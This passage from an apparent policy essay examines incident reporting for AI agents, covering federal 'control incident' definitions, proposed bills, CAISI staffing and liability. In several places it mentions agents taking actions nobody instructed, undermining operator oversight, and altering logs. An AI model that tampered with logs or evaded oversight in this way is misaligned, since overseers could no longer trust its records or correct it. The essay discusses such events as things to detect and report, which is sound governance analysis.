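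To shorten those delays, companies need to look for incidents and keep the evidence. The most detailed guidance so far on how to do this is a set of voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. It does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, stresses that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The altered log, which might never be reported to California, would probably qualify here, or at least be a near-miss. The agencies also ask developers to keep logs that agents cannot tamper with and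 to find the root cause of an incident before they resume work.

GovAI would make much of it compulsory. It wants reporting laws to cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to specify which records developers must preserve. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users, victims and other witnesses as well as companies.

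Two federal bills that IFP supports would directly cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, including whether it involved internal use. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further by requiring developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. That would make research automation reportable before any accident, although "materially" leaves much room for disagreement, as METR's months of work on the pace at Anthropic suggest.

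A more ambitious proposal would define in advance what counts as an incident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit security flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, then investigate the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

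The last of these powers could shorten the deciding delay more than any deadline would. If the agency could order a repair within a month instead of waiting 18 months for a new law, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in the meantime, rather than 23. The definition of an incident is also well designed, because a company that makes a stronger safety claim has to report more of the evidence against that claim.

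But Ortega's proposal covers only models in public use. He notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal deployment, and after July those cases look more urgent. Under the original proposal, OpenAI would have had no case for its research prototype, so the attack could not have weakened any claim in one. Only Sol's participation might have triggered a report.

IFP's recommendations cover who would act on a report. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's centre of expertise on AI, to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. An earlier IFP plan gave CAISI 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. Before any emergency, CAISI would draw up guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk and commitments about what should happen if a company crosses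 one. The commitments might include moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work or to products for ordinary customers. IFP does not argue that conditions already justify this, and it does not want the government to commit to following the plan. That caution makes the idea easier to accept, but officials would still have to decide, possibly during a crisis, whether to use it.

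International action would need more preparation. IFP thinks American authorities could enforce domestic limits today by threatening legal action, but that doing so might cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. It therefore wants the government to use its new dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines, and to build technology that would let each country check what the other's data centres are doing. Without such technology, the incident channel announced in September depends on each side's willingness to admit its own accidents.

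### Lawsuits, trade secrets and cost

Hoefer points out that a candid report also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors, because it states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The AI Agent Accountability Act could make this problem worse. It would hold a developer responsible for dangers it knew about, so a search like Anthropic's could produce evidence against the company that ran it. The Act would also cover dangers the developer "had reason to know" about, which limits the advantage of not looking, but a nervous lawyer might still advise against a search.

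GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. The protection would have to be narrow, because a developer that could avoid all liability by reporting would have less reason to prevent the accident. A sensible compromise might stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue over the harm. The task force's reported twelve-month limit on liability looks broader, though its terms are not public.

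IFP thinks concerns about trade secrets are manageable. Publishing general facts about how AI progresses would reveal little, because the leading companies in the United States and China probably know them already. IFP also thinks the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial cost of disclosure. Yet it does not want a law to force companies to publish that information. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. A company could therefore comply with everything IFP wants Congress to require without disclosing how fast it is progressing.

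The government's costs would be modest, but a broad definition of an incident could overwhelm the staff. At Anthropic, automated monitors pass about fifty transcripts a week to people. If five companies each had to report that many, an agency would receive 13,000 reports a year. If each report took an investigator two working days, the reports would occupy about 118 investigators, nearly two thirds of the staff in IFP's plan. Companies would also have to preserve the records, reconstruct what happened and write the reports. Simpler forms for near-misses would help, as would letting developers report similar cases together.

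Officials might also struggle to understand what they received. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a federal workshop in May where participants warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. The participants recommended common report formats and better preservation of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry paper published the same month, also called for giving the right people timely information they could act on.

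Hoefer argues that people can dismiss one strange event, but a collection of reports shows which failures keep recurring and which safeguards catch them. Building that collection takes time, and an agency with a backlog of old cases could miss a new kind of failure. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government would not simply wait for companies to describe their own safety work. It would need people who could question that work, which is the best argument for placing some of CAISI's staff inside the companies. They would see ordinary runs as well as failed ones, and could tell a minister or a senator whether an altered log was a rare event or a common one.
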